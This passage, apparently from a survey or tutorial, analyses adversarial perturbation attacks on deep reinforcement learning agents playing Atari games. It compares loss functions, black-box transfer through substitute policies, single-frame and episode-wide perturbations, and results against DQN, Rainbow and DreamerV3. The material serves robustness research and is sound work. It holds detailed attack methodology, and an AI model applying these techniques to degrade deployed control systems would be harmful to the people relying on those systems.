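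A random start gives PGD a direction, but following it can make the preferred action more likely. Suppose that the noise in the example moves the observation from (2, 1) to (2.01, 0.99). The probability of up is now slightly above its clean value and the probability of stay slightly below, so the gradient points towards more up and less stay. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, PGD ends at (2.6, 0.4). The cross-entropy has risen from 0.83 to 0.94, as intended, but the probability of up has also risen, to 0.84. Noise in the opposite direction would have led to (1.4, 1.6) and a cross-entropy of 0.98. An attacker can run PGD from several starts and keep the best result, but this takes more computation. A one-hot target avoids the problem because the gradient at the clean frame always points towards a lower probability for the preferred action.

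The order of the two distributions matters. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) swaps them and raises $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. This quantity is smallest when $q$ puts all its weight on the preferred action, so the clean distribution is usually not its minimum. In the example, its gradient at the clean observation is $(-0.283, 0.141)$, which has the same signs as the one-hot gradient and so gives the same FGSM perturbation. The swapped loss therefore uses all the clean probabilities and still has a nonzero gradient for the first step.

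### Policies without probabilities

The example also shows why a loss on a DQN's choice of action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If the three logits are Q-values, the policy's output at (2, 1) is (1, 0, 0), and the loss on up is $-\log 1 = 0$. The loss is still 0 at (1.9, 1.1) and at (1.6, 1.4). Once stay has a higher Q-value than up, the probability of up drops to 0 and the loss jumps to infinity. Where the loss is constant, the attacker cannot use the gradient to find which direction leads to the jump.

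Huang and colleagues repaired this by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

$$y_a = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which they set to 1. A lower temperature makes the distribution sharper, and a higher one makes it flatter. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still played its highest-valued action. The softmax keeps the actions in the same order, so the self-label is the action the DQN would have taken anyway. A perturbation that makes another action the most probable therefore also changes what the agent does. With $T = 1$, the example gives the same gradient and perturbation as before.

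The sharpness of these probabilities depends on the scale of the rewards, and they do not measure how often the agent would take each action. Training adjusts a classifier's logits to produce sensible probabilities at a temperature of 1. Q-values instead estimate returns, which are unbounded and differ in scale from game to game, as Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) stress in *Policy Distillation*, a paper on training one network to copy another's policy. Multiplying every reward in a game by 20 would not change the best way to play, but it would make accurate Q-values 20 times larger.

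Large gaps between Q-values can make the attack fail. Suppose the Q-values in the example are $(20x_1, 20x_2, 0)$, so the clean observation gives (40, 20, 0). The earlier perturbation still works, because (1.4, 1.6) gives (28, 32, 0) and the agent stays, but FGSM no longer produces it. The softmax probability of up is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the derivative for up, $1 - 1$, becomes 0. The probability of stay, about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, does not round to zero. FGSM therefore leaves the first input alone and raises only the second, which gives Q-values of (40, 32, 0), and the agent still moves up. If the gap between up and stay were above about 104, the probability of stay would also round to zero and FGSM would change nothing.

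Classifiers have had the same problem. Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced networks with very large logits. The fast gradient sign attack at first failed on them, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) attributes this to gradients that were almost always zero. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows that dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax restores the gradients, and that the defended networks are then no more secure than ordinary ones. A DQN with widely spaced Q-values could look robust for the same reason, even if nobody had tried to defend it.

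On Atari games, however, the gaps tend to be small. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.04 makes the best action only 4% more probable than the second-best. Rusu and colleagues got their best copies of Atari policies with a temperature of 0.01, at which the same gap makes the best action about 55 times more probable.

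The gradient doesn't vanish when the softmax is nearly flat, but the step lowers the preferred action's Q-value relative to the average of the others, instead of concentrating on the runner-up, which is usually the easiest to promote. One way to avoid choosing a temperature is to skip the softmax and raise the best alternative's Q-value minus the preferred action's. Zhang and colleagues use that difference when they train DQNs to keep the same preferred action under attack. In the rescaled example, its gradient is $(-20, 20)$, and FGSM finds the right perturbation again.

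### When the self-label is wrong

An attack on a single step can lower the expected return even if the policy is not optimal. The self-label only needs a higher Q-value than the action that replaces it, where the Q-value is the expected return if the policy acts as usual afterwards. This condition can still fail, because the attack may switch the policy to an action that is as good or better.

Suppose that in the example the ball is heading straight for the paddle. Staying wins the point, for a return of 1, and moving either way loses it, for a return of −1. The policy mistakenly prefers up. Before the attack, a policy that samples its actions has an expected return of $0.245 - 0.755 = -0.51$. After FGSM, the expected return rises to $0.495 - 0.505 = -0.01$, so the attack improves the agent's play while more than doubling the loss on up.

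It is hard to measure directly how often trained policies make such mistakes, but results from Rusu and colleagues suggest that they are not rare. The researchers trained new networks to copy a DQN's choices from records of its play, without any rewards. On Q\*bert, a copy trained only on the DQN's preferred actions scored 48% more than the DQN, and one trained on a softmax of its Q-values scored 55% more, so the DQN's preferred actions must have left much room for improvement. On Pong, where the DQN already played well, the copies scored about the same.

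Huang and colleagues excluded poor policies by keeping only training runs that came within 80% of the maximum score, but this does not establish that the preferred action is right in any particular frame. Pattanaik and colleagues, whose attack needs Q-values, assume that training has brought these close to optimal. They add that this is true in the limit for Q-learning with a table of values, but that nobody has proved it in general for neural networks.

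According to Wang's theorem, an optimal policy's probabilities follow a softmax of its Q-values, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\mu_s}$, with a constant $\mu_s$ for each state. An attacker could then rank all the actions by their probabilities under the policy, without access to any Q-values. The relation makes sense for a policy that is optimal subject to a required amount of randomness, since an unrestricted optimal policy would give inferior actions no probability. Wang also uses the attack during training, when the policy is not yet optimal, and accepts that it may then fail to lower the return.

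Even when the self-label is right, other actions may be right too. Pong has six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three different effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or does nothing. Suppose the outputs called "up" and "stay" in the example both moved the paddle up. The attack would still raise the loss from 0.41 to 0.90 and change the top action, but the total probability of moving up would fall only from 0.910 to 0.900.

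Duplicate actions do not fully account for the attacks on Pong. Kos and Song shifted a single frame along the adversarial direction and a random direction, and mapped the action their agent chose at each point. The map was a patchwork of small regions, even after they merged the duplicate actions. Merging also does not remove near-ties, where actions have different effects but nearly equal values. Rusu and colleagues say these are common in Atari games, where the agent acts many times a second and one action seldom makes much difference to the return.

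In many frames, the agent's choice of action doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues give the example of the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) compares two moments in a game of Pong. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball is near the paddle, changes the agent's action from up to down and makes it miss the ball, but a perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the reward.

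The self-label loss treats the two frames alike, and an attack may well succeed more easily in the one that does not matter. Lin and colleagues take nearly even probabilities as a sign that all the actions are about equally good, but nearly even probabilities also make the top action easy to change. The attacker in the example needs an $\epsilon$ above 0.5 to change it when the logits are (2, 1, 0), but only above 0.05 when they are (0.1, 0, 0). A count of changed actions can therefore overstate the harm. For instance, Gross and colleagues mapped the positions and speeds at which FGSM changed the policy's action in Mountain Car. Many of them are around the starting position, where one wrong push won't necessarily stop the car from reaching the top within its 200 steps.

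## What the method did to Atari policies, with and without access to the network

Raising the loss on a policy's preferred action does not necessarily lower its return, so the attack has to be tested on agents that play whole games. Huang and colleagues tested it on agents trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random initial weights and kept at most three. Only one policy was good enough to keep for Seaquest with A3C. All the agents had the same small network architecture, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

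In many cases, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The attack could greatly reduce the return in every game and against every training algorithm. DQN policies were the most susceptible, especially to $\ell_\infty$ attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This may be partly because a DQN always plays its top action, while an agent that samples from its action probabilities will sometimes still play the action it preferred before the attack.

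At a given $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attacks did the most damage. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, an attack could fully change about 28 pixels, or about seven per frame. In one Pong frame, the best attack within this budget drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

The advantage of $\ell_1$ comes partly from how Huang and colleagues matched the three limits. Any perturbation that meets the $\ell_\infty$ limit also meets the $\ell_2$ limit, and any that meets the $\ell_2$ limit also meets the $\ell_1$ limit. An ideal attacker could therefore never do worse with $\ell_1$ than with either of the other two.

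### A change that rounding would erase

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of an 8-bit brightness level. The attacker can move a pixel from level 100 only as far as 99.75 or 100.25, and rounding puts it back at 100. Huang and colleagues mention that the attacked and clean inputs are identical once converted to 8 bits. The attacker must therefore change the numbers after the computer has converted the image to a finer scale.

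Suppose a robot's camera delivers 8-bit images. An attacker who intercepts them can change a pixel only by whole levels, so the smallest usable $\ell_\infty$ budget is about four times 0.001. If the attacker alters the scene instead, the light changes before the camera rounds it. A shift of a quarter of a level would then push roughly one pixel in four over a rounding threshold and change it by a whole level. The average shift would still be about a quarter of a level, so some of the attack could survive. But the attacker would have to control the light that precisely at every pixel in every frame, and the camera's own noise could easily be larger than the shift.

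Attacks with budgets of whole levels also work, though their effect is not always as large. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, used the self-label loss to attack an A2C agent that plays BankHeist. A budget of one level, nearly four times the one that halved many of the returns in 2017, cut the agent's return only from 1,228 to 972. A budget of three levels cut it to 697. Random noise within the same limits left it at 1,223 and 1,064, respectively.

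*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) limited the number of altered pixels instead and changed each one by a whole number of levels. Without access to gradients, the attacker submitted altered inputs to the policy, read the action probabilities, and improved the best candidates with a genetic algorithm, using up to 400 trials per frame. On Breakout, changing one pixel cut the return by more than half for agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, another actor-critic method. On Q\*bert, changing two pixels cut a DQN's score from 10,000 to 0. Each pixel could change by the full brightness range, so a person might notice it. In Space Invaders, A2C's return fell faster than DQN's as the number of pixels grew, so DQN is not always more fragile than A2C.

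### Attacking a policy through a substitute

Huang and colleagues' two black-box attackers both compute perturbations for a substitute policy trained on the same game and add them to the target's inputs. The researchers tried this with every pair of retained policies for each game. In one test, the substitute was trained with the same algorithm as the target, and in the other it was trained with a different one.

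The attacks did the most damage with full access to the network, less with a substitute network trained with the same algorithm, and the least with a substitute trained with a different algorithm. Even the last of these lowered the return significantly in most games, especially with larger budgets. With the $\ell_1$ limit, a substitute trained with a different algorithm was nearly as effective as full access for most combinations of game and algorithm. All the networks had the same architecture, so the tests do not show whether the perturbations would work on a network with a different one.

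It was not obvious that adversarial examples made with one policy's network would fool another policy. Two image classifiers for the same task can learn from the same photographs, but a policy collects its own training data by playing. Agents that start from different weights make different early moves, see different parts of the game, and could end up relying on different features of the screen.

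In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested an easier case. They trained a second Q-network on the stored experience of one that played Pong. More than 70% of the perturbations made for the first network also affected the second. This held for both FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes the few pixels that most promote a chosen output. Both networks had learned from the same frames, so this result cannot explain why policies with separate experience share weaknesses.

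One explanation is that each game forces policies to rely on some of the same features. A good Pong policy has to follow the ball, whichever algorithm trained it, so a fake ball can mislead any such policy. This would also fit the finding that $\ell_1$ attacks, which can draw such objects, transfer best. But it does not explain why faint $\ell_\infty$ perturbations also transferred.

Behzadan and Munir also used transfer to attack an agent that was still learning. The attacker trained one DQN to lose at Pong, then trained a copy of the target by watching the target play. At each step, the attacker found the move that the losing DQN would make and perturbed the frame so that the copy would choose it. The target's reward soon fell below that of an agent learning without interference and stayed there.

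### Rewriting frames that the agent has already seen

Huang and colleagues perturbed the whole stack of four frames at every step, although the agent had received three of them earlier. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, object that such an attack has to change the agent's memory. At step 5, for example, the network receives frames 2 to 5, so the attacker must alter frames 2, 3 and 4 after the agent has stored them. Someone who intercepts images on their way from the environment to the agent can alter only frame 5 at that step.

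Attacking the stack can also change a pixel by more than $\epsilon$, depending on how the program is written. Each frame appears in four successive stacks. If the program stores the altered frames and alters them again at each step, a pixel can move by up to $4\epsilon$, or about one brightness level when $\epsilon = 0.001$. If the program goes back to the clean frames each time, the change stays within $\epsilon$, but the agent receives up to four different versions of the same frame.

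Hussenot and colleagues instead perturb only the newest frame. If $\hat{o}$ marks a frame that the attacker has already altered and $\eta_t$ is the new perturbation, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\eta_t\| \le \epsilon} J\big(\theta, (\hat{o}_{t-3}, \hat{o}_{t-2}, \hat{o}_{t-1}, o_t + \eta_t), a^*\big)$$

The self-label $a^*$ is the action the agent would have preferred if all four frames had been clean. The attacker now controls 7,056 values instead of 28,224. If the gradient were spread evenly over the stack, then under the linear approximation each new perturbation would raise the loss by only a quarter as much, although the earlier perturbations are still in the stack and may help the attack.

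The attack was still very effective when Hussenot and colleagues tested it in Space Invaders on DQN and on Rainbow, a version of DQN with several later improvements. Changes of at most 0.1 brightness levels cut the return by more than half, and 0.2 levels reduced the agents to the score of a random player. Random noise with the same $\ell_\infty$ limit did much less. They did not attack the full stack of frames on the same agents, so it is unclear how much the restriction weakens the attack. Their method answers the objection about memory, but 0.1 levels is only 0.0004 on the scale from 0 to 1, and rounding would erase an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of that size too.

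### One perturbation for a whole episode

Computing a new perturbation for every frame takes time that an attacker may not have during play. Hussenot and colleagues therefore also recorded one episode, summed the gradients from all its frames, and used the sum to make a single mask that they applied to every later frame. These masks did not work with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but with an $\ell_2$ limit, a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ level reduced Rainbow to random play. For a frame of 7,056 pixels, this budget is a total length of 84 levels, enough to change 100 pixels by 8.4 levels each, so much of such a mask could survive rounding. DQN needed a budget of about 2, according to the same researchers' shorter paper, *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*.

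In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) took this further by computing a perturbation from a single frame and using it throughout another episode, or even in another game. The agents were Double DQNs, which overestimate Q-values less than standard DQNs do. Korkmaz limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm to a size at which random noise barely affected the score. In the table, 0 means the agent scored as well as usual, and 1 means it scored as badly as if it had taken the worst action in every state.

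| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New for every frame | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| One, from another episode | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| One, from another game | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| Random noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

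In five of the six games, reusing one perturbation did more damage than computing a new one for every frame. Korkmaz looked at the agent's actions to find out why. In JamesBond, the new perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions from one frame to the next, while the reused one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the constant push left the agent stuck in a place it could have escaped with almost any other action.

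A linear policy shows how a single perturbation can work in many states. Suppose the policy gives each action $a$ a score $w_a^\top s$ in state $s$ and takes the action with the highest one. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the state raises the score of action $b$ by $\epsilon \|w_b\|_2^2$ in every state. The other actions' scores rise less if their weights point in sufficiently different directions. Korkmaz proves that the policy is then highly sensitive to perturbations in the direction $w_b$, provided that taking action $b$ lowers the return in enough states and the gaps between the scores are neither too small nor too large.

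This explains why one perturbation can work throughout a game, but not why networks trained on different games would be sensitive to the same one. Korkmaz attributes this shared sensitivity to "non-robust features" that the games have in common, which are patterns that help an agent choose actions but that small changes can alter. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same finding as evidence that the policies learn an approximately linear structure.

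The evidence that agents trained on different games share a weakness is mixed. The figures in the table come from an attack that tends to change only a few pixels. With a second attack that lacks this tendency, perturbations from another game had almost no effect in BankHeist, CrazyClimber or TimePilot, where all the scores were below 0.04. The comparison with random noise is also imperfect, because Gaussian noise spreads over the whole image. A random pattern concentrated in a few pixels would have better tested whether the agents share a specific weakness or are just sensitive to strong local changes.

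Some perturbations made for ordinary agents also worked on agents that had been trained to resist attacks. One reduced a Pong agent with this training to the worst possible score, and another lowered the score of a CrazyClimber agent with this training by 66% of the range between its usual score and the worst possible one.

### Are policies more fragile than classifiers?

Sun and colleagues argue that policies are easier to attack than image classifiers, and ran a small experiment to check. They took a DQN trained on Pong and a classifier with a similar architecture trained on CIFAR-10. For each input, they picked a random wrong action or class and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels. The attack succeeded every time on the DQN and 15% of the time on the classifier.

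They propose two reasons. The first is that cross-entropy training keeps pushing the correct class's score above the others, while DQN training only teaches the network to predict returns accurately and doesn't reward keeping its Q-values far apart. The second is that agents tend to use much smaller networks than modern classifiers, and larger networks can be more robust. Network size may matter in general, but it cannot explain this result, because the two networks had similar architectures.

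The number of inputs may also have contributed. A standard Pong agent receives 28,224 values and a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 3,072, so the same $\epsilon$ gives the attacker about nine times as many small changes to add up. Tanay and Griffin, who object to the linear explanation, dispute that this makes a network easier to attack, but the experiment does not rule it out. The experiment also covers only one game and one classifier.

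Hussenot and colleagues provide further evidence that small changes can control a DQN's actions. They used perturbations to make a DQN copy a Rainbow agent, which is usually the better player. In Space Invaders, a budget of about 1.5 levels raised the DQN's score almost to Rainbow's. A single FGSM step could stop the DQN from taking its preferred action but was too imprecise to make it take a particular one, which required iterative attacks. With a budget of 5 levels, they made a network with random weights play about as well as Rainbow.

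These experiments show that it can be easy to change an agent's action, but doing so may barely reduce its return, since the easiest switches may be between actions of nearly equal value. A fair comparison would have to measure how much return the agent loses. Sun and colleagues' own results for BankHeist show that this loss can be modest even with a budget of one level.

### Rainbow and DreamerV3

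Atari is still a standard test. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses six Atari games, including all four from the 2017 experiments. But the agents and attacks have changed, and budgets are now often much larger.

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked Rainbow agents with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their attack does not need the target's parameters or a substitute policy. One network learns to predict the target's return from its play under attack, and a second learns to produce perturbations that lower that prediction. Training took 80,000 game steps and 400,000 queries to the target, after which the attack needed no more queries. The average score fell from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien.

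An attack with full access that maximises the change in the action probabilities at each step did less damage, leaving scores of 21, 15 and 3,364. Access to the network therefore does not always help an attacker more than a better objective does. The most damaging attack, by Sun and colleagues, had both access and a better objective. It uses a learned adversary to direct a gradient attack, and it reduced the Pong score to −21, the lowest possible.

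The same method harmed DreamerV3 far less. This agent learns a model of its environment and chooses actions from a running summary of everything it has seen. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the method three times the budget, 24/255, and DreamerV3 still scored 17 in Pong, compared with 21 without an attack. Under four other existing attacks, it scored between 7 and 19. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the running summary dilutes perturbations that change from frame to frame.

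They designed their own attack to avoid this. They first collected 600 perturbations that lowered the agent's estimate of its return and extracted the 32 directions that best described them. During play, the attacker searched only among combinations of these directions and smoothed the result from one frame to the next. The attack reduced the Pong score to 3. As in Korkmaz's experiments, a perturbation that kept pushing in similar directions did more damage than one recomputed freely for every frame.

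Dilution is only one possible explanation for DreamerV3's resistance. The results are averages over five episodes, and the attacks began only at step 200 of 1,000. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also did not test a version of the agent without the running summary, which would have shown whether the summary protected it.

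## Which loss over actions best predicts lost reward

Most of the attacks on Atari agents described so far lower the probability of the preferred action without controlling which action the agent takes instead. Some wrong actions lose more reward than others, so researchers have also proposed losses that take the other actions into account. Three losses are common for policies that choose from a short list of actions.

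The best-action loss is the self-label loss under another name. The attacker raises

$$-\log \pi(a^* \mid \hat{s}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The worst-action loss, which Pattanaik and colleagues proposed, also requires Q-values. The attacker finds the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state $s$ and lowers

$$-\log \pi(a^- \mid \hat{s}), \qquad a^- = \arg\min_a Q(s, a)$$

The action-difference loss, from Zhang and colleagues, has no target action. The attacker raises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

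$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{s})}$$

### The worst action may be out of reach

The small policy from the earlier example has logits of $(x_1, x_2, 0)$ for up, stay and down, and its clean observation is (2, 1). Suppose moving up always wins the point, for a return of 1. Staying wins nine times in ten, because there is usually still time to move, so its Q-value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Moving down always loses the point, for a return of −1.

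The worst-action loss has a one-hot target on down, so its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$(0.665 - 0,\; 0.245 - 0,\; 0.090 - 1) = (0.665,\; 0.245,\; -0.910)$$

The third logit is fixed, so the input gradient is (0.665, 0.245). FGSM subtracts $\epsilon$ from both inputs to lower the loss. The best-action step subtracts $\epsilon$ from the first input and adds it to the second. The last column gives the expected return for a policy that samples its action from the probabilities.

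| Attack | Logits | Probabilities of up, stay, down | Top action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | up | 0.77 |
| Best-action, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 0.405, 0.495, 0.100 | stay | 0.70 |
| Worst-action, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | (1.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.619, 0.228, 0.153 | up | 0.65 |
| Best-action, $\epsilon = 2.1$ | (−0.1, 3.1, 0) | 0.038, 0.921, 0.041 | stay | 0.73 |
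| Worst-action, $\epsilon = 2.1$ | (−0.1, −1.1, 0) | 0.404, 0.149, 0.447 | down | 0.08 |

If the policy always takes its top action, the better loss depends on the budget $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the worst-action step doesn't change the action, while the best-action step makes the agent stay and cuts the return from 1 to 0.8. With $\epsilon = 2.1$, the worst-action step makes the agent move down and lose the point, while the best-action step still makes it stay. The best-action attack changes the action with any $\epsilon$ above 0.5, but the worst-action attack needs $\epsilon$ above 2 because it must push both other logits below zero.

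If the policy samples its actions, the worst-action step does more damage at either budget. Even a small increase in the probability of moving down loses a lot of reward, so the step doesn't have to change the top action. A larger budget makes the best-action attack slightly less harmful to this policy, because the attack moves probability to stay from down as well as from up.

### A large change in the policy can be harmless

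The action-difference loss has a zero gradient at the clean observation, so the attacker has to start from a slightly perturbed one. With $\epsilon = 2.1$, the final perturbation depends on that starting point. If the attack ends at (−0.1, 3.1), the agent stays and the KL divergence is 1.66. If it ends at (4.1, −1.1), the agent becomes more confident in moving up, which is harmless, and the divergence is 0.83. The perturbation that makes the agent move down and lose the point has a divergence of only 0.31, well below that of the harmless one.

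Zhang and colleagues motivate the loss with a theorem about how much value an attacker can take from a policy. Let $\tilde{V}$ be the value under the strongest possible attacker. The theorem states that

$$\max_s \big(V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big) \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which for a short list of actions is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. It is never more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is why a KL divergence can take its place. The constant is

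$$\alpha = 2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) \max |r|$$

The theorem gives an upper bound. If no allowed perturbation changes the policy much, no attacker can do much damage, which is a good reason to train policies that change little. But the theorem does not show that a large change in the policy does a lot of damage, which is what an attacker needs.

The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower a value by more than 200. The bound improves on that limit only if the attacker can move less than about 1% of the action probability in every state.

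### What supports the worst-action loss

Pattanaik and colleagues argue for the worst-action loss with a theorem and an experiment. They define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take $a^-$, the action with the lowest Q-value. They then prove that the optimal attack minimises the worst-action loss, since $-\log \pi(a^- \mid \hat{s})$ falls exactly when $\pi(a^- \mid \hat{s})$ rises. This result follows from the definition and would hold even if the worst action were hardly worse than the others. It doesn't establish how much reward the agent loses when the worst action becomes more likely but the agent still doesn't take it.

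The experiment compares four attacks on a Double DQN in Mountain Car and in Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart:

- One FGSM step on the best-action loss, as in the work of Huang and colleagues.
- Repeated gradient steps on the worst-action loss, ending wherever the last step leads.
- A search along the gradient of the worst-action loss. The attacker computes the direction once and tries many random step sizes. For each one, it finds the action that the agent would take and looks up that action's Q-value in the true state. It keeps the perturbation with the lowest Q-value.
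- The same search with random noise in place of the gradient direction.

The search along the gradient did the most damage, and the search through random noise came second. Both did more damage than FGSM and repeated gradient steps on the worst-action loss. The random search used no loss and chose among its samples by their Q-values, so much of the advantage over FGSM must have come from searching. A fairer test of the loss would have run the same search along the gradient of the best-action loss.

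Experiments on cart-pole can't distinguish the two losses, because it has only two actions. Lowering the probability of the preferred action raises the probability of the other by the same amount, so both gradients point in the same direction.

The small policy shows how random search can beat a search along the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, only about 1.4% of the allowed perturbations make the agent stay, and none makes it move down. An attacker who tries 200 random perturbations has a 94% chance of finding one that makes it stay, but a search along the worst-action gradient never finds one at any step size. Random search is easy here because the observation contains only two numbers. Mountain Car observations also contain two and Cart-pole observations contain four, while an Atari agent receives 28,224.

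### When action probabilities can replace Q-values

The worst-action loss uses the Q-values only to pick a target. An attacker who has them could instead minimise the expected Q-value of the action the agent takes:

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, Q(s, a)$$

Wang uses this to define an optimal perturbation at a single step. The definition counts every action by the reward it actually loses, so for the sampling policy with $\epsilon = 0.6$ it selects the worst-action step, which leaves an expected return of 0.65.

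Sun and colleagues treat this objective as equivalent to the worst-action loss when the policy is deterministic. That is true only if the attacker can make the policy take the worst action. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the attacker can make the deterministic version of the small policy stay but cannot make it move down, which is the worst action. Minimising the Q-value then makes it stay, while the worst-action step leaves it moving up.

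The attacker often has no Q-values. Wang's theorem gives a condition under which the policy's own probabilities are enough. Suppose that in each state the policy has the highest expected Q-value possible, given that its entropy (a measure of its randomness) must be at least some minimum $C_s$. The policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1, \quad -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) \ge C_s$$

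Give the first constraint a multiplier $\lambda$ and the second a multiplier $\mu_s > 0$. If every action has some probability, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a \mid s)$ must be zero at the optimum:

$$Q(s, a) - \lambda - \mu_s\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + 1\big) = 0$$

Solving for the Q-value gives

$$Q(s, a) = \mu_s \log \pi(a \mid s) + c_s$$

where $c_s = \lambda + \mu_s$ is the same for every action. This is the softmax relation $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\mu_s}$ in another form. Substituting it into the expected Q-value under attack gives

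$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, Q(s, a) = \mu_s \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \log \pi(a \mid s) + c_s$$

The attacker cannot change $\mu_s$ or $c_s$. Minimising the expected Q-value is therefore the same as maximising the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The perturbed policy is the first argument, as in the swapped cross-entropy described earlier. Each action has a fixed penalty, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger for actions that are less likely under the clean policy. Moving probability towards those actions therefore raises the loss from the first step.

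Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence would still give a zero gradient at the clean observation, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the policies are identical. Wang's loss avoids this by leaving out the perturbed policy's entropy, which the swapped KL divergence would subtract.

The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign in this formula, so anyone implementing the attack should use the formula instead. Following the pseudocode literally makes the agent more likely to take the actions it already prefers.

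The softmax relation is a strong assumption, and the small policy doesn't satisfy it. The log-probabilities of up and stay differ by 1, and so do those of stay and down. If the relation held, the two gaps in Q-value would also be equal, but they are 0.2 and 1.8. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, one FGSM step on the cross-entropy therefore pushes the agent towards staying and leaves an expected return of 0.70, although the attacker could have lowered it to 0.65.

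Standard training gives little reason to expect the relation between action probabilities and Q-values to hold exactly. It does not set a minimum entropy for each state, and it stops before the policy is optimal. Rare observations may also have had little influence on the probabilities. In a DQN with a softmax added for the attack, the relation holds by construction, but only for the network's own estimates of the Q-values. If those estimates are wrong, the attack lowers the estimated value of the chosen actions but not necessarily their true value.

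Even when the relation holds, the constant $\mu_s$ can differ from state to state. The attacker can then use the probabilities to rank the actions within a state, but not to tell in which states a mistake would lose the most reward.

### What the losses did to Atari agents

Sun and colleagues compared the three losses on 13 Atari agents, seven trained with DQN and six with A2C. They averaged each score over 1,000 episodes and gave every attack on the same agent the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, between 0.0002 and 0.005. They could not use the worst-action loss on the A2C agents, which have no Q-network. The table gives results for six of the 13 agents.

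| Agent | No attack | Best-action | Worst-action | Action-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 |
| DQN, Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| DQN, Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 1,752 | 356 | not applicable | 46 |
| A2C, Pong | 20 | −4 | not applicable | 18 |

Of the three losses, the best-action loss did the most damage to 11 of the 13 agents. The exceptions were the RoadRunner DQN, which scored only a third as much under the worst-action loss as under the best-action loss, and the Seaquest A2C agent, which scored only about an eighth as much under the action-difference loss as under the best-action loss.

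The best-action attack won most of these comparisons with less computation, since it took one FGSM step while the other two attacks took ten smaller ones. More steps would not have changed the two exceptions, because a ten-step version of the best-action attack with momentum still left the RoadRunner agent with 15,823 points and the Seaquest agent with 179.

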